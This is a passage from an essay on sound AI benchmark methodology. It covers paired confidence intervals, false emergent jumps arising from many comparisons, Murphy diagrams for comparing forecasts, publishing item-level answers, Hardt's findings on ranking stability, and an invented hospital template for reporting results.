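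Yorke therefore recommends choosing a small set of alternative set-ups in advance and repeating each one unchanged. A single repeat of the main set-up is not enough, because the rate of change between identical runs ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%. Even the unchanged default judge ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in three runs, because several models ranked near it had almost the same score.

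The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. When two models answer the same n questions, an evaluator can calculate the difference in score on each question. If these differences have mean d and standard deviation s, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

d ± 1.96 × s/√n.

Suppose two models answer 80% and 77% of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points, which includes zero. But if the first model alone is right on 60 questions and the second alone on 30, comparing them question by question gives an interval of 1.1 to 4.9 points. This interval is narrower because difficult questions lower both scores together, and the paired comparison removes that shared variation. The evaluator should calculate a paired interval for every metric in the set, since a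 lead that is clear under one metric may be too small to trust under another.

### When there are many comparisons

Each additional metric is also another chance to find a striking result by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues warned of this for emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, which has roughly 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family (220 × 40 × 10). (The preprint gives the total as about a million, which does not follow from its own figures.) If no ability ever appeared suddenly, but a test for jumps wrongly found one in 1% of cases, a search through all the combinations would still produce about 880 jumps, more than six times as many as the 137 emergent abilities on Jason Wei's list. The abilities on that list may be real, but a list of jumps is hard to interpret unless its compiler reports how many combinations they checked.

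The true number of combinations is probably lower, because some of the metrics, such as those for gender bias, make sense for only a few tasks. With three metrics per task, there would be 6,600 combinations and 66 false jumps. The false jumps would also tend to cluster, because metrics applied to the same answers often give similar results, so finding the same jump under three similar metrics is weaker confirmation than it seems.

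Researchers can guard against false jumps by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false jump below 5% across 88,000 combinations, each test could have an error rate of only about one in 1.8 million. With four or five model sizes per family, hardly any real jump would pass. It is more practical to search freely and then test each apparent jump again on new data. If the second test is independent and also has a 1% error rate, about nine of the 880 false jumps would survive. New questions are enough if the original ones caused the false jump, but if the cause was an unusual training run, the researcher has to train more models.

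Choosing the main metric in advance greatly reduces this problem, because the conclusion then depends on only one comparison. Comparisons on other metrics help readers judge how far to trust that conclusion.

### Comparing forecasts at every threshold

Proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two forecasters is better, as they did for the solar flare forecasts. For yes-or-no forecasts, a researcher can use a Murphy diagram to check infinitely many of these metrics at once. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains how the diagram shows when they can disagree.

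The chart is built from very simple scores. Imagine someone who takes a precaution whenever the forecast probability, p, is above a threshold θ. The elementary score at that threshold is

- θ, if they take the precaution and the event does not happen (a false alarm)
- 1 − θ, if they do not take it and the event happens (a miss)
- 0 otherwise.

The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If an inspection costs £5 and a fault costs £100, inspecting is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5%, so θ is 0.05.

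Up to minor technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of these elementary scores, and no weight is negative. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. If the event happens, the forecaster pays 1 − θ at every threshold from p upwards, and the total is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)²,

which is the usual formula. The log score uses a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which makes the same integral equal to −ln p.

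A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper score, because every proper score is a mixture of elementary scores with no negative weights. If the curves cross, some proper scores may favour one forecaster and some the other.

Suppose a company asks two models how likely each of ten software changes is to contain a security fault. Only one change does. Model P gives every change a probability of 1%, and model Q gives every change 30%. If the company inspects changes whose probability is above a threshold θ, the models lead to different decisions only when θ is between 1% and 30%. In that range, a company following P inspects nothing and misses the fault, for a loss of 1 − θ. If it follows Q, it inspects everything and has nine false alarms, for a loss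 of 9θ. The two losses are equal when θ is 10%.

| Threshold θ | Total penalty, P | Total penalty, Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Q |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Equal |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 | P |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |

The usual metrics also rank the two models differently. P has the better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), but Q has the better average log score (0.441 against 0.470). The log score gives a threshold of 2% about eight times as much weight as one of 20%, so it favours the model that is more useful when inspections are cheap. If an inspection cost £5 and a fault cost £100, following Q would cost a company £50 and following P would cost it £100. If an inspection cost £20, following Q would cost £200 and following P would still cost £100.

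A third model that gave every change a probability of 10%, the true rate, would be at least as good as P and Q at every threshold. The company could then prefer it without having to choose a particular proper score, such as the Brier score or the log score.

In practice, one forecaster rarely beats another at every threshold. Theory guarantees this result if both make ideal use of their information and the winner has everything the other has and more, but Ehm and colleagues note that forecasts are hardly ever ideal. Small samples can also produce an apparent win or hide a real one, so they plot the difference between the two curves with a 95% confidence band at each threshold. Each band covers only its own threshold, so a forecaster who seems better in a narrow region may still just be lucky. Nguyen and Fithian used such diagrams to check that their time horizon estimates improved on METR's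 approach across a wide range of thresholds.

The method applies only to scores for the probability of a yes-or-no event, so it cannot help someone choose between exact match and edit distance.

### Publishing the answers

Others can repeat these checks only if they have the model's answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for the LaMDA models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish, for each question, its content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. These data reveal faults that averages hide, such as a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones because its answer key is wrong.

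To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received, because the prompt template can affect the score.

The main objection to publishing test questions is that developers may train on them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing most of the questions and keeping a random portion private. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is a likely reason.

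### Whether rankings hold up better than scores

Even with careful checks, a model that scores 76% on one test may score 65% on another that looks almost the same. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that researchers should not expect scores to carry over between tests. He considers the ranking of models to be a benchmark's main scientific product.

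Popular image-recognition models from the 2010s rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, which matched ImageNet's size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, with noisy images from the web. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the accuracies changed but the ranking did not. This helps explain how the field could make progress while thousands of researchers used the same public test data, even though statistical theory gave reasons to avoid doing so.

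Hardt does not think this stability extends to today's language models. In the ImageNet era, researchers trained all models on the same data, whereas developers now use different and often secret collections of text. One model may beat another just because it has seen more material that resembles the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

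Benchmarks may rank models more consistently if every model gets the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) took 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, and trained each model briefly on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with the preparation. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

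The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones on any test. This size range alone cannot explain the improvement, because rankings of the same models agreed much less without the preparation. But because of it, the 88% probably overstates how well the method would rank models of similar strength. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which the preparation had odd effects, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not benefit from it.

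Equal preparation also matters to the dispute about emergence. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that after older and newer models received the same task-specific training, they followed the same scaling curve on MMLU, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes. Reported jumps largely disappeared, including some that the choice of metric could not explain.

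The method measures what a model could achieve after training. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but one that will use it as sold needs to know how it performs now. The method also requires a way to train the model, such as access to its weights, and a set of practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for practice questions by using reinforcement learning without a separate training set, and reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks.

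Model rankings can sometimes carry over from one test to another. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies, ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as their forecasts of real changes did (rank correlation 0.92). One model still fell from second place to fifth on the real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth there had almost equal scores. The evidence that the 12 models differed on the real changes was weak (p = 0.07), so their exact order is less reliable than the division into strong and weak models.

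Hardt's evidence mostly comes from changing the dataset while keeping the metric, usually accuracy. It therefore does not show that a ranking will stay the same when accuracy is replaced by a score that penalises errors. A ranking also does not show whether any of the models is good enough to use. For example, a hospital should not use the best of ten models if all ten give dangerous advice.

### Objections to using several metrics

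Computing more metrics gives a researcher more chances to find a favourable one. If two models are equally good and five metrics are independent, the chance that a given model scores better on at least one metric is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. This is a serious objection to computing many metrics and reporting a few. The objection is much weaker when the team names the metrics in advance and publishes all the results, because readers can then see any metrics on which the other model did better.

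Developers can also optimise for a fixed set of metrics, and an average of the scores can be exploited like any single metric. Requiring a model to improve on every metric is harder to exploit, unless the metrics share the same flaws. Developers therefore still need a separate metric to judge the finished model, and should change the published set when its scores stop agreeing with that metric.

The most practical objection is that a decision needs one rule. A buyer has to choose a model even if six metrics favour one and four favour the other. Counting metrics like votes would be a poor way to choose, since the count depends on which metrics somebody included. The buyer should decide by the main metric, because they chose it to match the intended use. If the alternative metrics rank the models differently, the buyer can look for the assumption behind the difference, such as how much harm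 an error does, and try to estimate it better. If they rank the models the same way, further argument about the metric is unlikely to change the choice.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Applying another formula to saved answers costs almost nothing. Rerunning an AI judge costs more. Yorke's 17 runs required 17,000 calls to the model, but a team could test two or three alternatives for far less.

### A reporting template

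In this invented example, a hospital compares two models, J and K, for answering staff questions about medicines. It fills in the first table before the test.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Target quality | Correct answers that staff can use without checking, and a clear "I don't know" when the model is unsure |
| Main metric | Net score per 100 questions: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −3 for a wrong answer |
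| Reason | The hospital's pharmacists estimate that a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good |
| Alternatives | An error penalty of 1; an error penalty of 9; equal weight for each of 12 classes of medicine; grading by pharmacists instead of an AI judge |
| Outside the set | Accuracy, because it treats errors and abstentions alike; the hospital will publish it for comparison with other tests |
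| Questions | 1,000 real questions from the past year, chosen at random, which neither developer has seen |
| Decision rule | Choose a model if it leads by at least 5 points on the main metric, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, and also leads on at least three of the four alternatives |

J gives 780 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and abstains 120 times. K gives 810 right answers and 170 wrong ones, and abstains 20 times.

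| Metric | J | K | J's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main metric | 48.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 (9.2 to 26.8) |
| Error penalty of 1 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 4.0 (−0.3 to 8.3) |
| Error penalty of 9 | −12.0 | −72.0 | 60.0 (37.2 to 82.8) |
| Equal weight for each class | 45.1 | 31.9 | 13.2 (3.4 to 23.0) |
| Grading by pharmacists | 44.0 | 28.0 | 16.0 (7.1 to 24.9) |
| Accuracy (outside the set) | 78.0 | 81.0 | −3.0 (−5.4 to −0.6) |

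| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| How often the result holds | J leads on the main metric and all four alternatives, but its lead is uncertain with an error penalty of 1 |
| What would reverse it | K leads if an error costs less than 0.43 points, which means that staff would want any answer with more than a 30% chance of being right |
| Unchanged repeat | J leads by 16.4 points on the main metric; 8% of J's results and 11% of K's change between right, wrong and abstained |
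| Other things tried | Two versions of the instructions, on 50 separate questions |
| Changes to the plan | None |
| Published data | Questions, instructions, settings, answers and grades for 800 questions; the hospital keeps 200 private for later tests |
| Conclusion | Choose J for this use. K answers more questions correctly, so it may suit staff who check every answer |
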